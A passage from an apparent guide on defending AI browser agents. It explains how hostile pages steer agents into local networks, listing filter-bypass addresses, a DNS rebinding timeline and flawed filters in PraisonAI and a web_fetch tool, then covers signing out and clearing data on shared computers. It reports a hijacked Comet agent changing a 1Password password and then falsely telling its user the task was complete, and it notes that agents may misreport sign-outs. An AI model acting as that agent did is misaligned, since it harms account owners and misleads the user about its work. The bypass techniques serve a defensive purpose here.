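| Browser | Prompt on by default | WebSockets |
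|---|---|---|
| Chrome | From version 142 | Planned for version 147 |
| Edge | From version 143 | Not at first; Microsoft planned to add them |
| Firefox | For all desktop users from version 153 | From version 154 |
| Safari | No sign of a release | No sign of a release |

Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) describes a gradual rollout that began with Firefox 151, and CyberInsider reports that version 154 shipped with the WebSocket checks. Apple's position is less clear. *Implement Local Network Access* (Reno, 2023), the request to build the feature into Safari's engine, WebKit, was still marked "new" in August 2026. Agents inside Android apps may also lack the protection, because many apps display web pages through WebView, a component that grants the permission automatically.

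### Why the prompt misses the agent

The draft applies to navigation in general, but Chromium applies it only to frames. Thompson confirmed to a colleague that people could still open their router's settings page without a prompt, because pages in the main window were "not currently in scope". Microsoft says it has no current plans to cover them in Edge either. An agent can therefore do the same. Chrome's limit on the addresses that Gemini can generate should stop Gemini from doing this, but the limit doesn't apply to another company's agent that controls Chrome.

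The rule is also weaker once a local page is open, because the browser classes that page as local and lets it contact other local devices without triggering the prompt. If a hostile instruction sends the agent to a compromised camera's control page, that page's scripts can try to connect to the printer and the file server.

Under the draft, any prompt goes to "the user", with no provision for a browser that an AI system operates. Who answers depends on the software. An agent that can act only inside web pages can't press a button in the browser's own window, but one that controls the whole screen might be able to. Automation software can usually grant permissions before the task starts, and a browser without a visible window can't show anyone a prompt. In the discussion below Thompson's announcement, Chao wrote that a website can never exempt itself, so the decision always belongs to the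 user or to the administrator who manages the browser. An agent shouldn't make that decision for them. An unattended browser should refuse, and in Chrome an administrator can set this with the LocalNetworkAccessBlockedForUrls policy.

The browser may also remember an old approval, and WICG warns that the approval can then still apply when a laptop moves to another network. Someone who let a media site reach a server at home may have given it access to the office network as well. The agent's separate profile avoids this because it starts without any approvals.

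### What the Radboud thesis found

Van Ieperen crawled the 45,000 websites mentioned in the previous section for a Radboud University thesis on how well the standard resists bypasses. In Chrome 144, the standard stopped several older tricks. The prompt appeared for 0.0.0.0, an address that Private Network Access had failed to block, and for loopback addresses written in an IPv6 form. Van Ieperen also concludes that the standard stops traditional DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes the address behind a name after the browser has accepted it. The draft requires the browser to check the address of each new connection, so changing the record doesn't help.

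The gaps Van Ieperen found are mostly small, one-way leaks. When a browser starts an encrypted connection to a site, its first message contains the site's name. He had a public page request an https address that led to a program on the same device. The program didn't support encryption, so the connection failed and Chrome showed no prompt, but the program had already received the name, which could carry an identifier. A test build of Firefox did show a prompt, but it sent the message even when the user refused.

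Like Meta's tracking, this requires a cooperating program on the device, and it doesn't let a website read the router's settings. Van Ieperen recommends asking for permission before the encrypted connection begins. Asking before any contact would prevent another leak, but his crawl found 73 attempts that would then trigger a prompt even if no program was listening. He worries that people who see too many of these prompts will approve them all.

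A rebinding attack that someone else published as Van Ieperen was finishing is more relevant to agents. It reportedly works despite the new rule because it opens the local page in a main window. Van Ieperen didn't test it, but an agent goes through the same gap whenever it opens a local address.

### A filter for every request

The agent's software needs a filter that also covers the main window. It has six steps:

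1. Parse the address with the browser's own parser, or one that follows the same standard. Allow only http and https, which rules out file:// addresses and the "view-source:" prefix that defeated Perplexity's first fix.
2. If the host is an IP address in any notation, convert it to the standard form. Otherwise, look up the name and collect every IPv4 and IPv6 address in the answer.
3. Extract any IPv4 address hidden inside an IPv6 one. Then compare all the addresses with the local ranges, and refuse the request if even one of them is local.
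4. Connect to an address that has just passed the check, without looking up the name again. Keep the original name for the request and the certificate check.
5. Repeat the process for every redirect, every frame and every request that a page makes by itself.
6. If a step fails or takes too long, refuse the request.

Step 3 rejects a name with one public and one local address because the browser might use either. Modern browsers try several addresses almost at once and keep the first connection that works. The list of ranges should also include 0.0.0.0, which some systems treat as the computer itself.

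The next table shows four addresses that get past simpler filters. The first three lead to the router at 192.168.1.1, and the fourth leads there only at certain moments.

| Address | What misses it | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| `http://3232235777/` | A search for "192.168." | Converting it in step 2 |
| `http://[::ffff:c0a8:101]/` | A list of IPv4 ranges only | Extracting the IPv4 address in step 3 |
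| `http://offers.account-check.test/`, whose DNS record is 192.168.1.1 | A filter that checks only numerical addresses | Looking up the name in step 2 |
| `http://news.account-check.test/`, whose DNS record changes | A filter that looks up the name separately from the browser | Using the checked address in step 4 |

An IPv4 address is a single 32-bit number, usually written in four parts for convenience. The router's address, 192.168.1.1, is 192 × 256³ + 168 × 256² + 1 × 256 + 1, or 3,232,235,777. Browsers also accept the single number and go to the same device. The IPv6 version, ::ffff:c0a8:101, contains the same address in hexadecimal, where 192 is c0 and 168 is a8. The prefix ::ffff: marks an IPv4 address in IPv6 notation. Some networks use the prefix 64:ff9b:: for a similar purpose, so a careful filter extracts the address from that form too.

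A developer should use a standard library to convert an address to its 32 or 128 bits, rather than list these notations by hand. The filter can then compare those bits with the ranges. Homemade code is prone to the kind of mistake that broke Browser Use's allowlist.

### DNS rebinding in a fifth of a second

In the last row of the table, the filter can do every check correctly and still let the agent reach the router. The attacker controls the DNS server for account-check.test. The address 203.0.113.10, from a range set aside for documentation, stands for the attacker's public server.

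| Time | What happens | DNS answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The filter looks up news.account-check.test | `203.0.113.10` |
| 20 ms | The filter finds a public address and approves the request | |
| 30 ms | The attacker's DNS server switches to a different answer | |
| 200 ms | The browser looks up the same name and connects to the router | `192.168.1.1` |

Each DNS answer includes a lifetime, during which other computers may reuse it. The attacker sets the lifetime to zero, so the browser looks up the address again. If the software had followed step 4, the browser would have connected to 203.0.113.10 and received the attacker's public page, regardless of the second answer.

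In a slower version of the attack, the browser loads the attacker's page from its public address, and a script on the page waits for the DNS answer to expire before requesting the same name again. By then the name resolves to the router's address. The scheme, host and port haven't changed, so the same-origin policy treats the router's reply as part of the attacker's site and lets the script read it. A filter that checks only when a page opens will miss the later request, so step 5 includes the page's own requests.

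Such attacks can do much more than read a status page. Van Ieperen's examples include MCP Inspector, a program for testing the connections between AI models and their tools. It ran on the developer's computer and didn't authenticate requests properly, so a website could use rebinding to run commands there.

### Two filters that failed

The web tools in PraisonAI, an open-source framework for building AI agents, shared a filter meant to block internal addresses. According to GitLab's *GHSA-vxgj-xg5c-p4h7* (2026), the filter checked only hosts written as IP addresses and never looked up names, although a comment in the code described it as catching names that led to internal addresses. An attacker could therefore get past it with an ordinary DNS record pointing to an internal address, without rebinding.

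PraisonAI's developers had already updated this filter once to recognise decimal and hexadecimal notation, which fixed the problem in the first row of the table above but not the one in the third. The package's file tools already looked up each hostname and checked every address returned, but its web tools did not. Separate filters in one program can easily become inconsistent, so all of the agent's tools should call the same one. Version 1.6.59 fixed the flaw, which the advisory rates as high severity, with a score of 8.5 out of 10.

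Looking up the name is not enough either. The security company Miggo describes a flaw, CVE-2026-30858, in an agent tool called web_fetch. The tool looked up the name and rejected private addresses, but then passed the original web address to a browser without a visible window, which looked up the name again. This left the same gap as in the timed example, and an attacker could use it to read internal services or, on some rented servers, cloud credentials.

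Miggo reports that the attack didn't work every time and might need several attempts. That gives little protection when an agent is browsing, because agents often reload a page that fails to open, and each reload gives the attacker another attempt.

### Where to put the block

A developer can put the rule in several places. The table assumes that a hostile page has already taken control of the model.

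| Where the rule is | Does it cover requests that pages make? | Does it survive a hijacked agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | No | No |
| The agent's "open page" tool | No, only addresses the agent opens | Yes, unless the agent has another way to connect |
| Browser policy | Yes, for the types of request it covers | Yes, if the agent can't change the browser's settings |
| Proxy | Yes, for all traffic that goes through it | Yes, if the agent can't go around it |
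| Firewall or separate network | Yes | Yes, if the agent can't change the firewall |

An instruction such as "never open local addresses" is easy to add and may stop the agent from opening them by mistake. But the model can ignore it, and it has no effect on a page's own scripts, such as AutoJack's. A filter in the agent's tool is more reliable because it is ordinary code. However, it can't detect what a page does after it opens, and an agent that can also run commands on the computer can bypass the tool.

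Browser policies cover the page's scripts, but Local Network Access doesn't cover pages opened in the main window. An administrator can add a list of forbidden addresses to cover those, but such lists normally compare only the text of an address, so they won't block a public domain name that resolves to 192.168.1.1.

For most developers, the best place for the six steps is a proxy, a program that makes connections on the browser's behalf. The browser sends the proxy the name of the site, and the proxy looks up the name, checks the addresses and connects to one of them. The browser doesn't look up the name again, so it can't end up connecting to an address that wasn't checked. Requests from redirects, frames and scripts also go through the proxy, so it checks those too.

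Chrome normally bypasses the proxy for localhost, loopback and link-local addresses, so the developer has to switch off this exception. WebRTC can also bypass the proxy unless the browser's settings forbid it. According to WICG's draft, Chromium classifies a page by the address of the proxy that delivered it. If the proxy runs on the same computer or in the office, public pages count as local, and Chromium stops asking for permission when they make local requests. The proxy then has to block those requests itself, because one that only records traffic would remove the browser's protection without replacing it.

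A firewall is a good second layer because it checks the address of each actual connection, regardless of the name, notation or redirect that led there. It should block the private and link-local ranges for the agent's machine, with an exception for DNS, because in many offices the router at 192.168.1.1 also answers DNS lookups. Allowing only port 53 on the router keeps its settings page, on ports 80 and 443, blocked. The agent can still reach outside websites because that traffic passes through the router without being addressed to it.

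A network firewall can't protect programs on the agent's own computer, because loopback traffic never leaves the machine. The agent therefore belongs in a virtual machine or a container where no other service runs. In a small office without a technician, a spare laptop on the router's guest Wi-Fi gives much of the same protection. Most guest networks can reach the internet but not the office's devices, though this is worth confirming with the test below.

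### An exception for one host and one port

Suppose a developer wants an agent to test an unfinished online shop at http://127.0.0.1:3000, on a computer that also runs a database on port 5432. The exception to the block should name the scheme, address and port, and the filter should apply it only after converting the host to a standard form and looking up its IP address. The filter then allows 127.0.0.1 on port 3000 and refuses the database, the router and every other loopback address. It treats a redirect from the shop to port 8080 as a new request and refuses that too.

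The browsers' own exceptions are too broad for this. Chrome's policy lets administrators specify which websites may make local requests, but not which devices or ports those sites may contact. Microsoft's policy for Edge 146 also exempts websites. Mozilla's *LocalNetworkAccess* explains that Firefox compares each entry on its exception list with both the site making a request and the device receiving it. Entries can't specify a port. An administrator who adds "printer.local" might mean to help a single support site, but the entry lets every website contact the printer without a prompt.

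The exception therefore belongs in the proxy or the firewall. A proxy usually can't identify which page caused a request, so a hostile public page open during the same task could use the exception too. For the shop, it is safest to allow only 127.0.0.1:3000 until the task ends, and then to delete the rule. If the agent runs in a container, 127.0.0.1 refers to the container itself, so the rule has to name the address at which the container reaches the developer's computer.

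An exception for an office device needs a fixed address. Routers often assign addresses temporarily, so the printer's address on Monday may belong to a file server on Friday. On a laptop, the exception should also apply only on the office network.

### Testing the block with a harmless server

A test needs a local page that contains nothing valuable and records its visitors. Python includes a small web server that does this.

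1. Create an empty folder and put in it a page that contains only an unusual phrase. From that folder, run `python3 -m http.server 8765 --bind 127.0.0.1`.
2. Open http://127.0.0.1:8765 in an ordinary browser on the same computer. The phrase should appear, and the server should print a line about the visit. Without this step, a silent server might only mean that the server doesn't work.
3. Ask the agent to open the same address. Then try `http://localhost:8765`, `http://2130706433:8765` and `http://[::ffff:127.0.0.1]:8765`, which all lead to the same place.
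4. In a domain you control, create a name whose DNS record is 127.0.0.1, and ask the agent to open it on port 8765. This is the test that PraisonAI's filter would have failed.
5. Have the agent open a public page of yours that redirects to the server, and another that loads an image from it. Chrome for Developers (2025) also links to a demonstration site that triggers various kinds of local request.
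6. If the filter has an exception, check that the permitted port works and that the next port doesn't.

The result depends on the server's log, because an agent may report that it couldn't open a page after its browser had already contacted the server. Any new line in the log after step 2 means the block failed, unless an exception permits the visit. A line of unreadable characters also counts, because van Ieperen's failed https requests produced such lines and still delivered their data.

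If the agent runs on another machine or in a container, 127.0.0.1 refers to that machine or container, so this test would pass whether or not the agent can reach the office network. The server should then run on an office computer, bound to that computer's private address, and the tester should open it from a second office computer before trying it with the agent.

Developers can test for rebinding without a hostile DNS server by replacing the lookup function in an automated test with one that returns a public address the first time and 127.0.0.1 afterwards. The software passes if it connects to the public address or refuses to connect. Developers should run the whole set of tests again after each update to the browser, the agent or the proxy, because an update can add a new kind of connection or reset the proxy's exceptions.

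## Signing out and clearing the browser on a shared computer

After the agent finishes with Tarn Paper's invoice, the office computer may still be signed in to the mailbox, the accounting software and the supplier's website. To keep the next person out of these accounts, the user has to sign out of all three and remove what the browser saved during the task.

### What the next person could use

Websites can store data in a browser in several ways besides cookies. A site's scripts can save short pieces of text in local storage. IndexedDB is a database that can hold more, and a webmail site might use it to keep messages for reading offline. A site can install a service worker in the browser, a script that can supply saved pages even without an internet connection. The browser also keeps its own records.

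| What stays behind | What the next person could do with it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Cookies | Open an account without a password | Clearing cookies and site data |
| Local storage and IndexedDB | Read drafts and offline messages; on some sites, use a sign-in token | Clearing cookies and site data |
| Service workers | Open a site's saved offline pages | Clearing cookies and site data |
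| Cache | Recover images and documents from pages the agent opened | Clearing cached files |
| History | Find out which bank or clinic the user has | Clearing history |
| Autofill | Fill in the user's address or card details | Clearing autofill data and saved cards |
| Saved passwords | Sign in again after everything else has gone | Deleting them in the password manager |
| Downloads | Open invoices and bank statements | Deleting the files, not only the browser's list of them |
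| Tabs that reopen at restart | Continue where the user stopped | Closing the tabs and turning off the restore setting |
| A browser account that syncs | Get passwords and history from the user's other devices | Signing out of the browser and deleting its local copy |

Deleting only the cookies can leave an account signed in, because some websites keep session secrets in local storage. NIST advises against this because a malicious script on the page could read them there. Chrome's option to delete "cookies and other site data" covers the first three rows of the table.

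### One session, two places

A website's server stores the session, typically as a record of who signed in and when they last did something, and the browser stores the token that gives access to it, usually a cookie. Deleting the token from the browser doesn't change the server's record, and the server will still accept any copy of the token.

The next person to use the computer has access to the browser and any tokens left in it. Someone with a copied cookie has only the token, but can use it from anywhere. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes how malware such as LummaC2 reads cookies from the browser's files or memory and sends them to a server. Criminals often then sell the access. On a shared computer, a colleague's download could have installed the malware.

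The table compares two invented sites. The first uses a cookie with no expiry date and ends the session after 30 minutes without a request. The second has a "remember me" option, and its cookie works for 30 days after sign-in, whether or not anyone uses it.

| What the user does | Next user, 30-minute idle session | Next user, 30-day session | Holder of a copied cookie, either session |
|---|---|---|---|
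| Closes the tab | Gets in if less than 30 minutes have passed | Gets in for the rest of the 30 days | Gets in |
| Closes the browser | Usually kept out, unless the browser restores its last session | Gets in | Gets in |
| Clears cookies and site data | Kept out | Kept out | Gets in |
| Signs out | Kept out | Kept out | Kept out only if the site ends the session on its server |
| Signs out of all devices | Kept out | Kept out | Kept out, if the site's button does what it promises |

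Signing out keeps the next user out of your account only if the browser has no saved password and no active Google or Microsoft session that would sign them in.

Each request restarts the 30-minute timer, so if the agent's last click was at 10:00 and a colleague opens the site at 10:20, the session lasts until at least 10:50. Y-Security's *Testing Session Timeout* (2022), a copy of guidance from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), says that a hijacker can keep a session active by sending occasional requests. Those requests would also keep the office computer signed in, because its browser and the hijacker's use the same session ID.

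Closing a tab usually doesn't notify the server, so it has no effect there. Sites could once try to report the end of a visit with a script that runs as the page closes, but browsers are dropping support for these scripts. According to Adaptiva's *Microsoft Edge x64 Version 154.0.4258.37*, a copy of Microsoft's release notes, unless a site specifically permits them, Edge 154 stops running them on 80% of page loads and Edge 155 will stop running them on all page loads.

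Closing the whole browser signs you out only if the site uses a cookie that expires when the browser closes. UT Austin's *Timeout inactivity and absolute* explains that Django, a popular framework for building websites, controls this with a single setting. NIST recommends that session secrets not survive a restart if anyone could copy and use them. A "remember me" cookie does survive a restart, so it's a poor choice on a shared computer.

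### Sign-out buttons that leave the session alive

Sites differ in what their sign-out button does. Some sites keep a record of each session on the server and can delete it when the user signs out, so every copy of the cookie stops working. Other sites issue a signed token that contains the account name and an expiry time, and their servers accept any unexpired token with a valid signature. To end such a session early, the site has to keep a list of cancelled tokens and check it on every request. Without that list, signing out deletes the token from the user's browser, but a copy still works until it expires.

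Some sign-out buttons are faulty. *OTG-SESS-006*, from an older edition of OWASP's testing guide, describes a common mistake in which a site gives the browser a new token but leaves the old session active. Anyone who puts the old cookie back is signed in again. Some sites do nothing except display a message confirming the sign-out. Developers can test their own site by saving a test account's cookie, signing out, restoring the cookie and opening a protected page.

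A sign-in through Google, Microsoft or an employer creates at least two sessions, one at the identity provider and one at the site. Y-Security's *Testing for Logout Functionality* (2026) warns that ending one may leave the other active. If the office manager signs out of the accounting software but not Microsoft, the next person may need only to click "Sign in with Microsoft" to get back in. If she signs out of Microsoft alone, she may still be signed in to the accounting software.

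Signing out of an account doesn't cancel other apps' access to it. When a user connects an app to an account, the app gets its own access token, which NIST notes can remain valid long after the user's session has ended. To end that access, the user has to remove the app in the account's security settings.

### The clean-up, in order

These steps assume that nobody else uses the browser profile.

1. Stop the agent and check that it hasn't left a payment or message half finished. A running agent could open a site again after the user has signed out.
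2. Sign out at each site, using the site's own button. The browser sends the session cookie with this request, and the server needs the cookie to know which session to end.
3. Sign out at the identity provider, then of the browser itself if it is signed in to an account. While a user is signed in to Chrome, clearing cookies doesn't sign them out of their Google account, and deleting synced history removes it from their other devices too.
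4. Close the sites' tabs, because an open page can save new data. Then clear cookies and site data, cached files, history and autofill, with the time range set to "all time". If the range is the last hour, a 30-day cookie from last week will survive.
5. Delete downloaded files and empty the recycle bin. Remove any saved passwords, payment cards and passkeys. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), from the body that develops web standards, mentions that the browser does not clear passkeys along with a site's data. The next person would still need the computer's PIN or a fingerprint to use one, but colleagues who share an operating-system account probably know the PIN.
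6. Close every window and quit the browser. On a Mac, closing the windows leaves the program running, and Chrome on Windows can continue in the background.
7. Reopen the browser and go to a page that requires a login, such as the inbox or the account settings. A site's home page won't do, because anybody can open it. Reload the page in case the browser is showing a stored copy. It should ask for a password, without filling one in or offering to continue as the previous user.

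The last step confirms that this browser no longer has a working session. It doesn't test whether a copied cookie would still work. For an important account, the user can check from their phone that the office computer no longer appears in the list of active sessions.

Clearing cookies before signing out can leave the user unable to end a session from that browser. Suppose she clears them during a 30-day session with Tarn Paper. The browser no longer has the session ID, but Tarn Paper's server will still accept it. When she returns to sign out, the site treats her as a new visitor and shows the login form. Signing in again starts a second session, and the ordinary sign-out button ends only that one.

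Clearing the browser's cookies deletes the session cookie, so the next person at the computer can't use that session. Somebody who copied the cookie earlier can still use it until it expires. To stop them, the account owner needs a button that signs out all devices or a password change that ends existing sessions.

### Guest windows, private windows and machines that reset

A browser can do much of this clearing automatically. The main options differ in when they delete data and in what they leave behind.

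| Option | What it deletes | When | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest mode in Chrome or Edge | Cookies, site data, cache and history from the guest session | When the last guest window closes | Downloaded files |
| Private window (Incognito in Chrome, InPrivate in Edge) | Cookies, site data, cache and history from private browsing | When the last private window closes | Downloads, new bookmarks and everything in the ordinary profile |
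| Disposable profile | The whole profile, including its passwords and extensions | When somebody deletes it | Downloads, and anything already synced to an online account |
| Machine that resets after each user | Everything saved on the computer, including downloads | When the user signs out or the computer restarts, depending on the setup | Files on network drives, USB sticks or online storage |

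On somebody else's computer, guest mode is usually better than a private window, because a private window belongs to an existing profile and may offer the owner's saved passwords. Both modes delete their data only when their last window closes. Private windows in the same Chrome profile share cookies, so a user who closes one but overlooks another stays signed in.

A disposable profile is more convenient for an agent that works as an extension, since it can keep the extension and a few logins for the length of a project. However, the user has to remember to delete the profile.

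A machine that resets itself gives the most reliable local clean-up because the user doesn't have to remember to clear anything. macOS deletes the guest user's home folder at logout, and managed guest sessions on Chromebooks discard their data when the user signs out. An office with ordinary Windows computers can get part of the benefit from the browser's guest mode. Edge 147 has a policy that lets an administrator enforce guest mode, according to devicebase (2026), which reproduces Microsoft's release notes.

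However, all four delete the cookie, as the user did when she cleared her cookies too early, and none reliably ends the session on the website's server. Steps 1 to 3 are therefore still worth doing, even in a guest window or on a computer that is about to reset itself.

### What the website can do

A website can limit the harm from a forgotten sign-out with an inactivity limit and an overall limit, which OWASP calls an absolute timeout.

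NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* sets limits according to how strong the sign-in must be. The first level allows a single factor, such as a password. The second requires two factors, and the third requires a cryptographic key that nobody can export from its device.

| NIST level | Overall limit | Inactivity limit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | Optional |
| Second | 24 hours | 1 hour |
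| Third | 12 hours | 15 minutes |

Most of these figures are recommendations, but the 12-hour limit is mandatory for sites that claim the third level. The current guidelines replaced the previous edition on 1 August 2025, according to the notice on the old *Digital Identity Guidelines*. The OpenID Foundation Japan's copy of *Authenticator Assurance Levels* lists the older second-level limits as 12 hours overall and 30 minutes of inactivity, so NIST has doubled both. A session that lasts 30 days without a new sign-in fits only the first level.

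OWASP's inactivity limits are much shorter than NIST's one hour. Mason's *Limit user session time*, a customer's request to a software company, quotes them as 2 to 5 minutes for high-value applications and 15 to 30 minutes for low-risk ones. James's *AppSec Cheat Sheet Session Management* suggests an overall limit of four to eight hours. OWASP's inactivity limits seem more suitable for an office where people change seats during the day. If a colleague sits down ten minutes after the user leaves, a five-minute limit will already have ended the session, while under NIST's limit it would still be open.

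A short limit can also interrupt a legitimate agent that spends a long time on another site, and then somebody has to sign in again. As a compromise, NIST lets sites at its second level accept just the password or a fingerprint after an inactivity timeout, instead of a full two-factor sign-in, provided the overall limit hasn't passed.

The server has to enforce both limits. NIST forbids sites from relying on a cookie's expiry date for this, because the date only sets when the browser should delete its own copy, and a thief's software can ignore it.

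A site can also clear up after itself with the Clear-Site-Data header, a line that its server adds to the reply when the user signs out:

`Clear-Site-Data: "cache", "cookies", "storage"`

The browser then deletes the site's cached files, cookies, local storage, IndexedDB and service workers. It deletes cookies across the whole registrable domain, so a reply from pay.tarnpaper.example also removes the cookies of www.tarnpaper.example. It deletes local storage, IndexedDB and service workers only for the origin that sent the header. The header works only over a secure connection, and it can't delete the identity provider's cookies, the browser's history, saved passwords or downloads. It also doesn't end the session on the server, so the site has to do that separately.

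### Device-bound sessions and their limits

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) make a copied cookie nearly useless. After a sign-in, the browser creates a cryptographic key pair and keeps the private key in the computer's security hardware, where malware can't copy it. The server issues a cookie that lasts only a few minutes. When it expires, the browser must use the private key to sign a challenge from the server before it can get a new one. *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained* (Delitz, 2025) gives an example in which the cookie lasts five minutes, so a thief on another computer could use it for at most that long.

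Google began gradually rolling out Device Bound Session Credentials in Chrome 145 for Windows and announced public availability in version 146 in April 2026. A gradual rollout on Mac began with version 147, according to Helme's *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*. Microsoft lists the feature as new in Edge 147. When Delitz checked on 3 October 2026, Apple had announced no plans to support it in Safari, and Mozilla's position on it was negative.

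The website has to support DBSC too. In May 2026, Google turned it on by default in Chrome on Windows for its own accounts, including personal ones (Google Workspace, *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, 2026). Few other sites seem to have followed. Helme believes his company's security-monitoring service is one of the first outside Google to use it in production (*We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, 2026).

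Report URI has offered Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) at every login since 1 September, and three weeks later 67.7% of its active sessions were bound to a device. The rest still used normal cookies, because browsers that don't support DBSC ignore the offer. Report URI's customers are mostly security professionals and developers, so the share at an ordinary online shop could be quite different.

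A session can also lose its protection without anyone noticing. In *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials*, Helme mentions two faults that turned bound sessions back into ordinary ones while everything appeared to work. Report URI's settings show users whether their current session is bound, but users of other sites may have no easy way to check.

Device binding doesn't stop the next person who uses the same browser profile, because that person is using the same computer and the same key. When the short-lived cookie expires, the browser automatically signs the server's challenge, whoever is at the keyboard. W3C's draft on Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) states in its non-goals that DBSC won't prevent an attacker who is on the user's device from accessing the session. Under the same draft, a bound session should also survive a browser restart.

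DBSC could make a forgotten sign-out more dangerous, because it gives websites a reason to keep people signed in for longer. NIST lets sites extend their time limits when they use device binding. Delitz suggests that businesses consider longer sessions, though he says the policy should still account for stolen devices. A longer session makes sense on a personal laptop but not on a computer at a reception desk, and the website usually can't tell the two apart.

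Clearing the browser has a stronger effect on a bound session. According to Delitz, deleting a site's data also deletes its keys. Nobody can then renew the session, so even a copied cookie stops working within minutes. But users can't easily tell which sessions are bound, so the order of the clean-up stays the same.

### Whether the agent should do the clearing

An agent told to sign out of everything at the end of a task can usually click the sign-out buttons, but it is a poor choice for clearing the browser.

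An AI agent asked to clear the browser may not finish. Many agents depend on a login in the same browser, so an agent that clears all cookies can sign itself out halfway through, leaving downloads and saved passwords in place. Chrome also blocks extensions from its own settings pages, so an agent that runs as an extension may not be able to open the page for clearing data.

The agent may also report that it has signed out when the session is still active. It relies on the message "You have signed out", but according to OWASP's old testing guide, some sites show that message without ending the session. A hijacked agent's report is even less reliable. After Comet was hijacked, it changed the password of a 1Password account and then told its user that the task was complete.

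The third risk is to other people. "Clear the browser" is unambiguous when only one person uses the profile, but in a shared profile it also covers a colleague's saved passwords and unsent drafts. "Empty the downloads folder" could delete the colleague's files too. The 290 reports of agents mishandling files, mentioned earlier, suggest this is a realistic worry.

The agent can still help by listing the sites where it signed in, the files it downloaded and any password it saved. The list may be incomplete, so the user should treat it as a reminder. Ordinary software is better for the deletion itself because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Chrome and Edge, for example, both have policies that delete chosen kinds of data every time the browser closes. The user should then do the final check.

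### If you have already left the computer

Somebody who remembers on the train home that the mailbox is still open can do most of the work from a phone.

1. Stop the agent, if it is still running and its app or website allows this remotely. Otherwise, ask someone you trust at the office to close the browser and lock the screen. This keeps passers-by out but doesn't end the sessions.
2. Start with the email account, because whoever controls it can reset other passwords. If the office browser might have saved its password, change the password first, or the next person can simply sign in again. Then choose "sign out of all devices", or remove the office computer from the list of sessions.
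3. Do the same at the identity provider, and then at the bank, the accounting software and other sites where the agent was signed in. Ending the provider's session may not end theirs.
4. If the browser was syncing, sign it out from the browser account's list of devices. Copies of the passwords may remain on the computer, so change the important ones.
5. Look for anything that has changed. In the mailbox, check the sent messages, forwarding rules and recovery address. Elsewhere, check recent payments, newly connected apps and new passkeys.
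6. Finish the local clean-up the next time you are at the computer. Signing out remotely doesn't delete downloads, history or saved passwords.

Some sites don't list a user's sessions, although security standards call for it. Fluid Attacks' *Allow users to log out* says that users must be able to see and end any or all of their sessions, because anyone with access to a device left signed in can use the account. Without a list, the next best option is to change the password. An older version of OWASP's security standard, which *Session Termination* reproduces, requires sites to offer to end all other sessions after a password change, so users can look for that option before saving the new password. If there isn't one, they can ask the site's support staff to end the sessions, and call the bank directly if the account can move money.

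## Clearing what the agent itself has kept

Clearing the browser data on an office computer deletes the mailbox's cookies, but the agent may still have the text of every email it opened. Much of that text is stored on the AI provider's servers, under the user's AI account, where the browser's settings have no effect.

| What the agent may have kept | Where it usually is | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
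| The conversation, with page text and screenshots | The provider's servers, and sometimes the agent's storage on the computer | Deleting the chat in the agent's history |
| Memories, such as "the user banks with Oakmere" | The AI account | Deleting the memory and the chat it came from |
| Action logs | The provider, the employer or a developer's folder | Whoever runs the log has to delete it |
| Files | The computer and the provider's file library | Deleting both copies |
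| Saved login states | A file on a developer's computer or server | Ending the session, then deleting the file |
| Connected accounts, such as Gmail | An access token on the provider's servers | Disconnecting the app |
| Cookies in a remote browser | The provider's computers | Signing out at each site, then clearing the remote browser |

The user should also sign out of the AI account. Otherwise the next person at the computer can open the agent and ask what was in yesterday's invoices, even if the mailbox is closed. Deleting a chat later from another device works only if nobody has already read it.

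### What OpenAI and Anthropic let users delete

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives separate rules for chats and files, and the cloud browser has its own settings. The table summarizes the two companies' help pages as of the dates given.

| Product and date | What stays after a task | How to remove it | Does deleting the chat remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT chats, 18 November 2026 | The conversation, even if the user archives it | Delete the chat | Yes, normally within 30 days |
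| ChatGPT files, 18 November 2026 | Files saved to Library or Space | Delete each file there | No |
| ChatGPT cloud browser, 28 November 2026 | Cookies and signed-in sessions | Clear cookies for one site or all sites in the cloud browser settings | OpenAI doesn't say |
| Claude in Chrome, 21 November 2026 | Side-panel sessions, including screenshots | Anthropic doesn't explain this in its safety guide | The sign-ins stay, because they belong to the user's own browser |

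The 30-day period has exceptions. OpenAI can keep a chat longer for security or legal reasons, or if it has already separated the chat from the user's account and identity. Anthropic can keep a copy of the latest screenshot in its record of an automatic safety check, and its safety guide gives no time limit. Users can also reopen side-panel sessions on their other devices, so a screenshot of the office accounts may appear in the history on a family laptop.

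OpenAI doesn't promise that deleting a chat ends the cloud browser's sessions, so users should assume they remain active. As in an ordinary browser, clearing the cookies may not end a session on the website's server, so it's safer to ask ChatGPT for control of the cloud browser, sign out on the site itself, and then clear the cookies. Users can clear cookies and history for the ChatGPT desktop app's browser in the app's settings.

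OpenAI warns that deleting a chat may not delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete every memory, chat and file that contains it, and disconnect any app that could supply it again. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

Some data can also stay on the computer. OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app* mentions chat titles and, in the older ChatGPT Classic app, temporary screenshot files. In August 2026, OpenAI added Computer History, an optional feature for business customers that records what people do in the apps and websites they choose. According to Collab365's *OpenAI gives Enterprise admins control over ChatGPT screen context capture*, the feature takes no screenshots, and users can view and delete the record. On a shared operating-system account, the record could mix several people's work, so it's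 best to leave the feature off there.

Retired products can also leave data behind. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* gives 90 days for removing deleted chats and screenshots, but that figure is for the discontinued agent mode and shouldn't be applied to the cloud browser. Deleting ChatGPT chats doesn't delete browsing memories or cookies from Atlas, and OpenAI tells users not to assume that uninstalling Atlas will delete them. Anyone clearing an old office Mac should check for both.

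These rules don't apply to Gemini, Copilot or Comet. Before using one of them on a shared machine, the user should check the vendor's current help pages for how to delete chats and memories, whether any remote browser stays signed in, and how long the vendor keeps deleted data.

### What agents store on the computer

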